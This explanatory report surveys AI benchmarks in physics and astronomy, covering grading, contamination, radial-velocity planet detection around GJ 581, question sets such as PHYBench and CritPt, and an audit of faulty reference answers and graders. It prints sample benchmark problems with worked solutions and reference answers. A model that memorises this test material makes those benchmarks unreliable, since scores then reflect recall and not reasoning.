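# Benchmarks for AI in physics and astronomy: what they cover, what they miss, and whether models can reason over raw data

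## What do these benchmarks test, and what counts as raw data?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. In physics and astronomy, researchers use benchmarks to measure how well large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do scientific work. Some benchmarks consist of exam problems. Others give the model telescope images, or a star's measured velocities from which it has to detect planets. Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025) sorted 283 benchmarks from all subjects in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* and noted that developers use the scores to compare models and to decide what to improve next. A physics benchmark that measures the wrong thing can therefore lead developers to misrank current models and to improve the wrong things in later ones.

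### Tasks, graders and scores

Each task states a problem and has a reference answer, which the benchmark's makers consider correct. A grader compares the model's response with the reference answer, and the score adds up the grader's verdicts. The grader can be code, another model or a person, and *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, compares the three. Code is fast and cheap, but it tends to reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as 1/√2 where the answer key has √2/2. A model handles free-form text better, but its verdicts can vary from run to run and need checking against experts' verdicts. Experts are the most trustworthy graders, but also the most expensive.

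In the simplest kind of test, the model reads a question and writes one response. An agent is a model that works in a loop with tools, running code, opening files and using what it finds to choose its next step, until it submits a result. An agent's score therefore depends on both the model and the software that runs the loop. Early mistakes can also affect later steps, so an agent that misreads a column in a data file may spend the rest of the task fitting the wrong data.

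An agent's closing message is also not good evidence of what it did. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that reports a successful booking, which evaluators should verify by checking whether the reservation exists in the airline's database. Evaluators therefore keep a transcript of every step. The AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, says in *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* that average pass rates are the usual way to report results for agents but can hide important differences if used alone.

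Models give different answers on different attempts, so most benchmarks allow several, and there are two common ways to count them. Suppose a model tries four questions four times each and gets them right 4, 2, 1 and 0 times. Mean@4, the average accuracy over the four attempts, is 7/16, or 44%. Pass@4, the share of questions that the model solved at least once, is 3/4, or 75%. Those are the same sixteen answers. (A stricter measure, pass^4, counts only what succeeds every time, and here it would be 25%.)

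Pass@4, the share of questions a model gets right at least once in four attempts, matters most when someone can recognise the right attempt. A programmer can run ten candidate programs and keep the one that works, but a physicist with four different values for an energy usually has no such test. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists check six benchmarks by hand. They treat mean@4, the average score over four attempts, as the better guide to reliability on a single attempt. The two scores can differ widely. On their corrected set of physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection written by experts, the fast open model GLM-5.3-Flash had a mean@4 of 51% and a pass@4 of 78%.

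Contamination and saturation can make a score uninformative even when the grader works. Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, which lets the model recall answers instead of reasoning. Ni and colleagues list the resulting inflated scores among the main faults of current benchmarks, and Ansari and colleagues point out that any benchmark built from public exercises and exams is vulnerable to contamination. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. GLUE, a set of nine English-language tasks from 2018, saturated quickly. A model beat the human score, and by 2019 researchers had a harder replacement.

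### From starlight to a claimed planet

An exam problem supplies settled facts, while someone working from measurements must first establish what the facts are. Take Gliese 581 (GJ 581), a small red star about 20 light-years away. A planet in orbit tugs its star back and forth, and the Doppler effect shifts the star's light towards the blue as the star approaches and towards the red as it recedes. GJ 581's planet e moves the star at only 1.7 metres per second, a brisk walking pace, which changes a wavelength by about six parts in a billion.

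*Statistical methods for exoplanet detection with radial velocities* (Hara and Ford, 2023) traces such a signal from the telescope to the announcement of a planet. A spectrograph spreads the starlight over a light-sensitive chip, and the first record is a count of electrons in each pixel. Software discards faulty pixels, corrects for the uneven sensitivity of the others, and separates the star's light from light leaking in from elsewhere in the instrument. Someone has to decide which pixels count as faulty and how to model the leaked light.

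The next stage is the calibrated spectrum, which gives brightness against wavelength. Lamps with known emission lines show which wavelength falls on which pixel. The software interpolates between those lines, and a different interpolating curve gives slightly different velocities. The Earth's own motion must also be subtracted, since it contributes about 30 kilometres per second, more than 17,000 times the signal of planet e. The spectrum still contains absorption by the Earth's atmosphere and sometimes scattered moonlight, and the analyst must choose how much to correct or discard.

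Analysts commonly measure a star's velocity by sliding a template of absorption lines along the spectrum until the two match best. Their choice of template determines which lines they rely on. The velocity's error bar depends largely on how many photons arrived. It covers noise, the random scatter that shrinks as measurements accumulate, but not systematic uncertainty, which is error from the instrument, the calibration or the assumptions. More data of the same kind does not average out systematic uncertainty. For example, an error in one night's wavelength scale shifts every velocity measured that night.

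The star also adds errors to the measurements, because its surface boils and its spots move in and out of view as it rotates. These errors are not independent of one another. If they were, Hara and Ford estimate that 200 measurements would be enough to measure the mass of an Earth twin to within 20%. The Sun's measured velocity varies by about 2 metres per second, while the Earth changes it by only 9 centimetres per second.

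A fitted orbit is a curve through the velocities. Each planet adds five numbers to the physical model: the period, the size of the velocity swing, the elongation of the orbit and two angles. The likelihood is the probability of the measurements given one particular choice of these numbers. For independent, bell-shaped errors it is proportional to

exp[ −½ Σ (vᵢ − mᵢ)² / σᵢ² ],

where vᵢ is a measured velocity, mᵢ the velocity that the physical model predicts for that moment, and σᵢ the error bar. The posterior runs in the other direction. It is the probability of the numbers given the measurements, and it is proportional to the likelihood times the prior, which expresses what the analyst thought plausible beforehand.

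Even with these tools, the analyst must decide how many planets to try, whether to allow elongated orbits and how to describe the star's variability. The computation is also unreliable. In one comparison that Hara and Ford cite, different methods of calculating the statistical support for a two-planet model disagreed by a factor of about 100.

Astronomers then have to decide whether the curve indicates a planet, and they don't always agree. *The CARMENES search for exoplanets around M dwarfs* (von Stauffenberg, Trifonov and colleagues, 2024) tabulates the planets reported around the star GJ 581. In 2007 the star was thought to have three planets, including d, with a period of 83.6 days. By 2009 the count was four, and d's period had been revised to 66.8 days. Later analyses found six planets in 2010 and five in 2012. New measurements came in over these years, but *Radial-Velocity Fitting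 Challenge* (Dumusque, Borsa and colleagues, 2016) attributes the disagreement mainly to how each team modelled the star.

Robertson, Mahadevan and colleagues (2014), in *Stellar Activity Masquerading as Planets in the Habitable Zone*, reexamined the spectra of GJ 581. They used a hydrogen line that tracks magnetic activity to work out that the star rotates once in about 130 days, roughly twice the period of planet d. When they removed the part of the velocities that varied with the hydrogen line, d's signal dropped to 1.5 standard deviations, far too weak to support a claim, while the signals of planets c and e grew stronger. Another supposed planet, g, disappeared too, because it had been a leftover from fitting a circular orbit to d's false signal.

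Critics wanted to fit the planets and the star's activity together. Robertson and colleagues agreed in *Response to Comment on "Stellar activity masquerading as planets"* (2015) that a joint fit was ideal, but argued that astronomers must first find ways to tell the star's activity from real planets. With newer data, von Stauffenberg and colleagues also find three planets and no planet d.

Strictly speaking, only the electron counts in this chain are raw data. Hara and Ford use the term in that sense, and add that hundreds of instrumental effects corrupt the counts, so nobody can currently compute a posterior directly from them. Writers on AI benchmarks use "raw data" more loosely, to mean uninterpreted measurements, and most tests said to use it start from calibrated data or a later stage. *STARGAZER* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of planet-finding by agents, mentions "real archival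 stellar spectra" but gives its agents finished velocities with error bars. In *A systematic evaluation of vision-language models for observational astronomical reasoning tasks*, Ren, Zuo and colleagues (2026) criticise earlier benchmarks for leaving "raw observational measurements" untested. Their own test, for models that take images as well as text, supplies colour composites, smoothed spectra and, in one task, simulated light curves (records of brightness over time).

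Starting late in the chain is reasonable, since much of the argument over GJ 581 also relied on already published velocities. But Robertson and colleagues made their case with the hydrogen line, which a table of velocities doesn't contain, so an agent that receives only the table cannot repeat the check.

### Five task formats

The tests in this field take five forms, and what most separates them is where the reference answer comes from.

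A closed-ended question has one definite answer, usually a number or a formula. The reference answer comes from a textbook, an exam key or a derivation by the expert who wrote the question. If the question is sound, another expert can derive the same answer from the question alone, without making observations.

Classifying an observation means choosing a label for an image, a light curve or a spectrum. Ren and colleagues take their labels from expert judgement or spectroscopic confirmation, except for simulated light curves, where the simulation supplies the type of object. Some labels rest on better data than the model sees. In one task, the model must tell from a small colour image whether a galaxy has a bright quasar at its centre, but the quasar labels come from spectra, so the image alone may not be enough to settle every case.

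Fitting a physical model means estimating the parameters of a known kind of system, such as the orbits of the planets around a star. The reference answer can be exact only in a simulation, where the test's makers put the planets in themselves. For this reason, Dumusque and colleagues used simulated velocities in a blind challenge for eight teams of human astronomers. One team saw a clear signal from a planet with a period near 20 days, but attributed it to the star, which rotated every 25 days, to avoid falsely claiming a planet.

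For real stars, the reference answer comes from a published paper and can go out of date. Liu and colleagues include GJ 581 among their real cases and, following the 2009 analysis, treat four planets as the correct count. An agent that reported the three planets astronomers now accept would fail. Published answers also reintroduce the risk of contamination, since a model that recognised the star could reproduce its orbits from training data, so Liu and colleagues remove the names of stars and instruments.

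In a paper-reproduction task, an agent receives the data behind a published study and has to reproduce the study's results. The reference answer is the published number. This tests a long series of steps, but matching the paper doesn't guarantee that the answer is correct, and an agent that makes a different but defensible choice in its analysis may miss the published number.

An open measurement leaves the method to the agent as well. The agent receives data and a question ("how many planets does this star have?") and must return a value with an uncertainty it can defend. The reference answer may be a value hidden in simulated data or a later, more precise measurement. If the result is new, no reference answer exists, and experts have to judge the analysis itself.

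This last format is the closest to research and the hardest to grade. According to Anthropic's guide, a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. A task about GJ 581 would have failed that standard badly in 2010. Anyone who follows the standard when building a benchmark will lean towards settled questions, which may partly explain why closed-ended questions are so common.

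In April 2026, Liu and colleagues wrote that existing physics and astronomy benchmarks draw on coursework, competitions or factual recall, which leaves open whether models can "reason over raw empirical data as a working researcher would". This description is too sweeping, because the benchmarks they cite include CritPt, whose questions physicists wrote specially about current research. But CritPt's questions are closed-ended, so the gap remains. The "raw" data in Liu and colleagues' own test are velocities with error bars, so the open question is the slightly narrower one of whether a model can work out what produced a set of calibrated measurements without being told how many planets to look for.

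## What do the physics question sets cover?

Most physics benchmarks consist of closed-ended questions. Benchmark papers often call these questions "open-ended" only because the model writes out its answer instead of picking one from a list. Between 2023 and 2026, the questions went from college textbook problems to calculations that can take a specialist a day. The material given to the model changed much less.

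### Textbooks and olympiads

*SciBench* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) contains 869 problems from ten college textbooks in mathematics, chemistry and physics. The three physics books, on general physics, classical mechanics and statistical thermodynamics, supply 291 of them. In one typical problem, the model must calculate how close Halley's comet comes to the Sun, given that its orbit has a period of 76 years and an eccentricity (a measure of elongation) of 0.967.

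Kepler's third law gives half the orbit's long axis as 76^(2/3), or about 17.9, times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The closest approach is that length multiplied by 1 − 0.967, which is 0.59 Earth–Sun distances, or 8.9 × 10¹⁰ metres. The reference answer is 8.8 × 10¹⁰ metres, and the grader accepts anything within 5%, so it would mark this answer correct.

The comet problem supplies the period and the eccentricity, which astronomers had to estimate from noisy velocities for the planets of GJ 581.

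Wang and colleagues kept only problems whose answer is a single number, so that code could grade the answers. When a textbook problem had several parts, they split it up or kept only the first part. To limit contamination, they looked for problems that were hard to find online as text and transcribed them from PDFs. In the version presented at a 2024 conference, the best setup was GPT-4 writing Python code, which averaged 43% over all ten books and scored between 23% and 34% on the three physics books.

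He, Luo and colleagues (2024) raised the difficulty and allowed more kinds of answer in *OlympiadBench*, which has 8,476 problems, 2,334 of them in physics. The name is a little misleading, because only about 900 of the physics problems come from the six physics competitions they list, led by the International Physics Olympiad. Most of the others are practice questions for the gaokao, China's college entrance exam. The physics problems cover mechanics, electromagnetism, thermodynamics, optics and modern physics, and 84% of them include an image.

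In one competition problem, a block of mass M and positive charge Q slides down a slope. An electric field of strength β(y₀ − y) pushes it upwards, where y is the block's height and y₀ its starting height. At what height is the net vertical force zero? There the electric force Qβ(y₀ − y) equals the weight Mg, so

y = y₀ − Mg/(βQ).

The angle of the slope is irrelevant, but GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, multiplied the weight by the sine of that angle. It apparently confused the vertical direction with a direction relative to the slope.

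Later questions in an Olympiad problem often depend on earlier results, so OlympiadBench supplies the earlier questions and their answers as context. A program grades answers that are numbers, expressions, equations, intervals or tuples (ordered lists). It compares numbers within a set tolerance. For expressions, it subtracts the model's answer from the reference answer and checks whether the difference simplifies to zero. The program can't grade proofs, so the main scores exclude them. When the benchmark was released in February 2024, GPT-4V had the best physics score, 10.7%.

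### From undergraduate courses to doctoral exams

Later sets covered university physics more systematically. *UGPhysics* (2025) contains 5,520 undergraduate problems, each in two languages, covering 13 subjects and 59 topics in mechanics and thermodynamics, electromagnetism, and modern physics. Each answer takes one of six basic forms or is a list that combines them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *PHYSICS* that the grader applies a rule for each form and uses a model as a fallback.

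Zhao and colleagues built a question set from the qualifying exams that physics students traditionally pass before starting doctoral research. Its 2026 revision has 1,034 problems in six fields: electromagnetism (211), classical mechanics (188), quantum mechanics (188), thermodynamics and statistical mechanics (182), atomic physics (145) and optics (120). In a typical problem, a spherical capacitor is filled half with one insulating material and half with another, and the solver must find the electric fields inside it and its total capacitance.

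Most of these problems require more than one answer, and a model gets credit for a problem only if every answer is right. Another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, grades each response using the question, the reference answers and a set of written rules. A number must be within 1% of the reference answer or match it when rounded, and an expression fails if it has a wrong sign, factor or exponent.

Zhao and colleagues also had to cut subquestions to make the exams gradable. They marked 2,730 to keep because these asked for a final result, and 752, more than a fifth of the total, to delete because these asked for a proof, an explanation or a drawing. The subquestions marked for deletion include those that require a student to justify a conclusion.

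GPQA, a set from 2023 with 448 questions in biology, physics and chemistry, uses multiple choice instead. In tests by GPQA's makers, summarised in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in the relevant field got 65% right. Skilled non-experts got 34%, although the non-experts spent more than half an hour on average and could search the web. The commonly used "Diamond" subset keeps 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, against 25% for random guessing.

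Questions that are hard to look up can still require little reasoning. In *PHYBench*, Qiu, Guo and colleagues (2025) reprint two of GPQA's physics questions and argue that they mainly test factual knowledge. In one, a student must choose which of four formulas describes a "depolarizing channel", a process that randomly disturbs a quantum bit. Two of the formulas are wrong because they square the quantum state, which no such process does, and a third is wrong because its probabilities don't add up to one. A student who knows these two general rules can eliminate all three and find the correct option without using the operators given in the question.

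### PHYBench and credit for near misses

Qiu and colleagues built PHYBench to require longer derivations and to use problems that models had not already seen. They had 178 physics students at Peking University adapt exercises, from high-school to olympiad level, into problems that are hard to find with a web search. Reviewers ran several models on the drafts to find ambiguous wording. Another 81 students then tried the problems, and Qiu and colleagues kept 500 of the 757. The problems cover mechanics, electromagnetism, thermodynamics, optics, modern physics and some advanced topics. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, wrote about twice as much text per problem on PHYBench as on OlympiadBench.

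Every problem is text-only and has a single formula as its answer, such as T = 2mg + 4mv₀²/l for the tension in a string. Under ordinary grading, a model that writes 2mv₀²/l for the last term scores zero, the same as a model that writes nonsense. Qiu and colleagues therefore added a partial-credit score based on *expression edit distance*.

The grader first simplifies both formulas and gives full marks if they are equivalent. It assumes all symbols stand for positive quantities, which helps it match formulas such as a√b and √(a²b). These are equal when a is positive, but the OlympiadBench grader could not match them.

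If the formulas differ, the grader turns each into a tree. Numbers, variables, functions and operations are the nodes, so 2mg becomes a multiplication with three branches. It then counts the cheapest set of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns the reference tree into the model's tree. Dividing this cost by the number of nodes in the reference tree gives the relative distance r, and the score is

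- 100 if r = 0,
- 60 − 100r if r is between 0 and 0.6,
- 0 if r is larger.

If the reference tree has 20 nodes, an answer with one wrong coefficient has r = 0.05 and scores 55 points. An answer with four such errors scores 40, and one with twelve scores 0.

The grader reduces the penalty for leaving out a whole term. For example, an electric potential might be the sum of an external field, a point charge and a dipole (a pair of opposite charges). Forgetting the dipole is a single physical mistake, but it removes many nodes. The grader therefore gives a penalty of 1 for each of the first five nodes in a missing block and 0.6 for each further node, so the penalty for a block of ten is 8 instead of 10.

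Qiu and colleagues say that partial credit makes 500 problems as informative as about 1,500 graded right or wrong. That figure looks too high. It comes from comparing each score's statistical error with the score itself, and that ratio improves whenever a grading rule raises every model's score, even if the models remain just as hard to tell apart. For example, DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro are about 12 points apart under both rules. By Qiu and colleagues' error estimates, that gap is 5.0 standard errors with partial credit and 4.5 without, an improvement that about 20% more questions would also bring. The gain is larger for some other pairs of models, but there is none for DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3.

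The score also weights all nodes equally and doesn't account for physical units. A wrong exponent can give a force the wrong units, yet may lower the score no more than a wrong factor of 2.

When the benchmark launched in April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best model, with 36.9% of answers fully correct and an edit-distance score of 49.5. The students averaged 61.9% and 70.4. Qiu and colleagues also looked for the first mistake in seven models' solutions to 50 of the problems. For most models, at least 90% of these mistakes came after the model had interpreted the situation correctly. Usually the model then wrote an equation that didn't hold, for example by assuming that angular momentum was conserved when a magnetic field was exerting a torque.

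The models also had to continue from partial solutions with planted errors. DeepSeek-R1 was right 97% of the time when it started from scratch, but only 37% when the partial solution left out an altitude. It was better at catching errors that checking the units could reveal.

### Research calculations

*Humanity's Last Exam* and *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, both from 2025, extend the same approach towards research-level problems. *Humanity's Last Exam* has 2,500 expert-level questions from many subjects, including theoretical physics. Some are multiple choice, and others require a written answer, which a model compares with the reference answer. Qiu and colleagues consider *Humanity's Last Exam* more a test of knowledge than of reasoning. TPBench covers only theoretical physics, with problems ranging from advanced undergraduate to research level.

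For *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) had more than 50 physicists write problems based on their own research. The set has 71 "challenges", comparable to the warm-up projects a supervisor might give a new graduate student. Each took more than 40 hours of expert work on average. Zhu and colleagues also broke the challenges into 190 smaller "checkpoints", which test single steps or simplified versions of the full problem.

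A challenge may change the conditions of a published result, apply a known method to a new system, or require a step left out of a paper. All the challenges are unpublished. Condensed matter, the physics of solids and liquids, has the most challenges (25), followed by quantum information (17) and atomic, molecular and optical physics (14). Gravitation, cosmology and astrophysics together have nine. Nearly half of the challenges belong to more than one area.

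Zhu and colleagues published one challenge in full. It is about a method for detecting errors in a quantum computer, whose basic units, qubits, are easily disturbed by noise. The method stores two qubits' worth of information in four physical qubits, and the spare capacity makes some errors detectable. In the problem, every operation on two qubits (a "gate") fails with probability p, and a failure is equally likely to be any of 15 types.

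The first checkpoint has two gates, each linking one pair of qubits. The task is to find the fidelity, which here is the probability that the final state is intact. For either pair, 3 of the 15 errors do no harm, so each pair stays intact with probability 1 − 12p/15, and the fidelity is (1 − 12p/15)².

In the second checkpoint, the experimenter throws away every run with a detectable error. A damaged pair can be wrong in three ways, each with probability 4p/15. The damage escapes detection only if both pairs are wrong in the same way, which has probability 3 × (4p/15)² = 16p²/75. Dividing by the share of runs that the experimenter keeps gives

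F = 1 − (16p²/75) / (1 − 8p/5 + 64p²/75).

If gates fail 1% of the time, about 0.002% of the kept runs are wrong, compared with 1.6% of runs without error detection.

The full challenge has five gates and a fifth qubit that helps catch errors. Each gate can either work or fail in one of 15 ways, so there are 16⁵ combinations, just over a million. The answer is a ratio of two polynomials in p, each with terms up to p⁵. OpenAI's GPT-5 failed in all five attempts without tools but succeeded in four when it could run code, so keeping track of the combinations was probably a large part of the difficulty.

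Zhu and colleagues deliberately chose quantities with complicated answers like this one, including long decimals, large integers and elaborate formulas, because they are hard to guess. Many results in physics come out as 0, 1/2 or π regardless of the details of the system, so a model can reach them with faulty reasoning. Where they couldn't avoid a yes-or-no question, they grouped it with related questions and required the model to answer all of them correctly.

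A model first solves the problem in its own words and then copies the answer into a code template. The grader checks numbers against a tolerance set by the expert, tests formulas for algebraic equivalence, and runs submitted Python functions on test cases. The answers to 70 challenges are secret. Developers submit their models' answers to a server that grades only complete sets, at most ten a day, which makes it hard to find an answer by trial and error.

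When the benchmark launched in September 2025, GPT-5 averaged 5.7% on the challenges over five attempts, and 12.6% with code and web search. No other model exceeded 2%. On the checkpoints, GPT-5 scored 15.3% when it had to build on its own earlier answers and 20.0% when it received the correct ones, so earlier mistakes explain only a small part of its failures.

Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) say that FrontierScience and PRL-Bench include some research-level problems. In *TheoPhysEval*, they used only problems of this kind. They collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists and did not remove those that models could already solve, so that the set would represent ordinary research calculations. Many contributors changed the conditions of a problem from one of their recent papers. For example, one had solved a black-hole problem in five-dimensional spacetime and asked for the four-dimensional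 case. Redoing the calculation took about a day, even for one of the original paper's authors.

Chandra and colleagues simplified the grading by asking for numbers instead of formulas. The problems assign a value to every quantity, including some that don't affect the answer, and the answers are decimals that are hard to guess. Agents can write code, and in one version of the test they can also search the literature. Newer models have beaten all the launch scores given for the older sets. By October 2026, the agent GPT-6-Astra had solved 98% of the problems in TheoPhysEval.

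### Broad in theory, thin in data

The table lists the sets roughly in order of level.

| Set | Level | Physics covered | Answer format | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciBench | College textbooks | General physics, classical mechanics, statistical thermodynamics | One number | Code, 5% tolerance |
| OlympiadBench | College entrance exam to international olympiad | Mechanics, electromagnetism, thermodynamics, optics, modern physics | Number, expression, equation, interval or tuple | Code |
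| PHYBench | High school to olympiad | As OlympiadBench, plus advanced topics | One formula | Code, with partial credit |
| UGPhysics | Undergraduate | 13 subjects | Six basic forms, or a list of them | Code, with a model as fallback |
| GPQA | Graduate | Physics alongside biology and chemistry | One of four options | Code |
| PHYSICS | Doctoral qualifying exam | Six core fields | Numbers, formulas and short text | Model |
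| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert | Theoretical physics among many subjects | Multiple choice or written answer | Model |
| TPBench | Advanced undergraduate to research | Theoretical physics | Includes Python functions | Includes test cases |
| CritPt | Entry-level research | Eleven areas, most often condensed matter | Numbers, formulas, Python functions | Code, expert-set tolerances |
| TheoPhysEval | Research | Eleven areas of theory | Numbers | Automatic |

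Together, the sets cover most of the theory physicists learn and a fair sample of the calculations theorists do in research. Some areas have few questions, such as fluid dynamics and biophysics, which have only two challenges each in CritPt. Chandra and colleagues found it easier to get hard problems with checkable answers in some fields, such as quantum field theory, than in others, so requiring checkable answers affects which physics gets tested.

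The question sets contain almost no measured data at any level. A few problems come close. In one SciBench problem, the model has to read a particle's potential energy off a graph before calculating its speed, but the graph is an exact curve with no scatter or error bars. A fluid problem in TheoPhysEval requires the agent to simulate the flow over a plate and then analyse the velocities, but it generates those velocities itself from known equations.

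CritPt also has challenges that Zhu and colleagues label experimental. Since a model cannot run equipment, these are about designing or interpreting an experiment under stated conditions. The quantum-error challenge specifies that all 15 types of gate error are equally likely and that every gate fails at the same rate. Someone working with a real quantum computer would instead have to establish from noisy measurements whether these assumptions hold, and if either were false, the formula for the fidelity would be wrong.

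## Have models already mastered well-posed physics problems?

In September 2026, Ansari and colleagues published an audit of physics benchmarks, which found that most of the "wrong" answers were due to faults in the tests. After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol, one of OpenAI's leading models, scored between 79% and 95% on six question sets. Published scores from mid-2026 had suggested that models had not mastered well-posed physics problems. GPT-5.6-Sol had solved 32% of the CritPt challenges and 47% of the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Physicists who used such models in their own work had a better opinion of them, and the audit explains most of this discrepancy.

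### Counting the errors

The audit covers UGPhysics, PHYBench, CritPt, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, PRISM-Physics and CMT-Benchmark. PRISM-Physics has 1,401 advanced problems based on existing exercises and exams, and CMT-Benchmark has 50 questions on condensed matter theory written by researchers. Ansari and colleagues left out questions with images and took 100 questions each from UGPhysics, PRISM-Physics and PHYBench. They gave three leading models four attempts at each question.

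Physicists then assigned each case to one of three categories:

- Model error: the question and the reference answer are sound, and the model's answer is wrong.
- Grader error: the model's answer is right, but the grader rejects it.
- Benchmark error: the question or the reference answer is defective, for example because the question omits an assumption that the solver needs and cannot infer.

The auditors dropped the defective questions from four of the sets and, where they could, repaired those in CMT-Benchmark and CritPt. The table shows GPT-5.6-Sol's scores. Each score averages four attempts (mean@4), except the first CritPt score, which averages five.

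| Set | Questions | Score | Benchmark errors | Grader errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 → 87 | 26.5% → 90.2% | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 → 74 | 13.0% → 94.6% | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 100 → 82 | 83.0% → 92.1% | 18 | 3 | 1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, physics | 202 → 116 | 47.3% → 78.7% | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 → 49 | 61.0% → 87.2% | 30 | unknown | 2 |
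| CritPt | 70 → 54 | 32.3% → 87.5% | 21 | unknown | 5 |
| Total | | | 194 | 95 | 19 |

Of the 308 errors, 63% were benchmark errors, 31% grader errors and 6% model errors, but this total combines two kinds of count. On the first four sets, every case was an answer from GPT-5.6-Sol that the grader had rejected. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, the auditors had no record of the original verdicts on individual questions, so they reviewed every question they could and counted the defective ones, whether or not the model had lost marks on them. On the first four sets alone, the model was at fault in only 12 of 250 rejections, or 5%.

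Faulty grading also distorted the models' ranking. On PHYBench, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro originally led GPT-5.6-Sol by 20 points. After correction, GPT-5.6-Sol led by a fraction of a point, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was less than three points behind.

### Correct answers that scored zero

In one PHYBench problem, three identical balls touch each other on a smooth table, and a rope around them at the height of their centres holds them together. A fourth ball rests on top. Each ball weighs P, and the task is to find the tension T in the rope.

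The centres of the four balls form a regular tetrahedron, so the line from the top ball to each lower one makes an angle with the vertical whose cosine is √(2/3). Three contact forces N support the top ball, which means that 3N√(2/3) = P and N = P/√6. The horizontal part of N, which pushes each lower ball outwards, is N/√3 = P/(3√2). The rope leaves each ball in two directions 60° apart and so pulls it inwards with a force of 2T cos 30° = √3 T. Setting the two forces equal gives

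T = P/(3√6).

GPT-5.6-Sol gave this answer. Multiplying its top and bottom by √6 gives the reference answer, √6P/18, so the two are equal. PHYBench's grader still gave the model 0 points, without even partial credit. The grader is supposed to simplify both formulas before comparing them, so it may have failed to read the model's answer.

The PRISM-Physics grader was even less reliable and rejected 48 correct answers in a sample of 100 questions. On a question about a diver slowing down under water, GPT-5.6-Sol's answers differed from the reference answers only in details such as writing bx/m instead of (b/m)x, and the reviewer called the two responses identical.

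### Questions with a missing assumption or a wrong answer

CritPt's challenge 44 is about the Kitaev honeycomb, a model of magnetism with a quantum spin at every corner of a honeycomb grid. Each spin interacts with its three neighbours, through a different one of its three components for each. All the interactions have strength 1. The task is to find how many states share the lowest energy, how many of them belong to a class called "flux-free", and what that energy is to three decimal places.

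The question does not include the formula for the energy, and physicists write it in two ways. Some use Pauli matrices, σ, and others use spin operators, S, which are half as large. Since every interaction multiplies two of these together,

SᵢSⱼ = (σᵢ/2)(σⱼ/2) = σᵢσⱼ/4,

the energy is four times smaller in the second convention. Both conventions are common, and the question doesn't indicate which one to use. The number of states is the same either way, so a model can understand the physics perfectly and still give an energy that the grader rejects. The auditor repaired the question by adding the formula with Pauli matrices.

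Other questions had wrong reference answers. In one from Humanity's Last Exam, an observer sees four stars with the same angle between every pair. A second observer, moving relative to the first, sees a 90° angle between stars 1 and 2, and star 3 at 135° from each of them. If θᵢⱼ is the angle between stars i and j, what is (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄) for the second observer?

In special relativity, all observers agree on the value of

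(1 − cos θ₁₂)(1 − cos θ₃₄) / [(1 − cos θ₁₄)(1 − cos θ₂₃)].

For the first observer it is 1, because all the angles are equal. It must therefore also be 1 for the second observer, so the ratio in the question equals (1 − cos 90°)/(1 − cos 135°) = 1/(1 + √2/2) = 2 − √2, or about 0.59. GPT-5.6-Sol gave this answer. The reference answer was −√2, which is impossible because 1 − cos θ is never negative. The question's author had derived the right expression and then made an arithmetic mistake.

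One PRISM-Physics question asks for an electron's time of flight but gives no distance, speed or other data. The reference answer is 33 nanoseconds, but GPT-5.6-Sol replied that nobody could determine the time from the question.

### How reliable are the corrected scores?

The corrected score on Humanity's Last Exam depends almost entirely on which questions the auditors removed. GPT-5.6-Sol averaged about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the audit and about 91 out of 116 afterwards. Its score rose because the auditors removed 86 questions, and the same happened on UGPhysics. On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, however, the number of correct answers rose sharply because the new grader accepted answers that the old one had rejected.

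Removing the 86 questions was right if they really were defective. Ansari and colleagues say that the model often solved these questions correctly despite a wrong reference answer, so they had not simply removed the ones it found hard. But two reviewers who independently checked 84 of the 98 rejected questions from Humanity's Last Exam disagreed on 24, which a third reviewer then decided. In 13 of these disagreements, one reviewer blamed the question and the other blamed the model. Even if the model was at fault in all 13 and could never solve those questions, its corrected score would fall only from 79% to about 71%.

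The review process may also have favoured the model. On these four sets, reviewers saw an AI-generated preliminary review with each question, which could have influenced their judgement. They also recorded a benchmark error whenever a question was defective, even if the model's reasoning was wrong too, so the count of 12 model errors is a minimum.

The auditors did not check for wrong answers that the grader had accepted. On the four sets, they reviewed only the 250 questions on which the grader had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol's answers and counted the other 252 as correct. Some of those passes could be false, for instance if the model guessed the right option in a multiple-choice question or made the same mistake as the question's author. On Humanity's Last Exam, 104 of the 116 remaining questions are unreviewed passes, and the model had up to five attempts at each. A defective question also stays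 in the set if GPT-5.6-Sol matched its reference answer, and it can then count against other models. Small differences between models on the corrected sets therefore mean little.

Contamination may also have inflated the 90% score on PHYBench. The benchmark's makers have published solutions to only 100 of its 500 problems, and Ansari and colleagues used those 100, so some of the correct answers could have come from memory.

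### Why did the CritPt score rise so much?

CritPt is the hardest of the six sets, and its correction is the most difficult to check. Zhu and colleagues keep the reference answers secret, so the auditors had to solve the challenges themselves. They had enough specialists to cover 56 of the 70 challenges, and of those 56 they repaired 19 and dropped two.

Little of the 55-point increase came from repairing the questions. On the 56 challenges in their original wording, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% against the auditors' answers. Repairing the defective questions and dropping two raised this to 87.5%. The rest of the increase came from the other differences between the two tests: the selection of challenges, the reference answers, the grader and the tools available to the model.

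The selection could explain only part of the difference. Even if GPT-5.6-Sol had failed all 16 challenges that the auditors left out, it would have scored 67.5% on the full set, more than twice the published figure.

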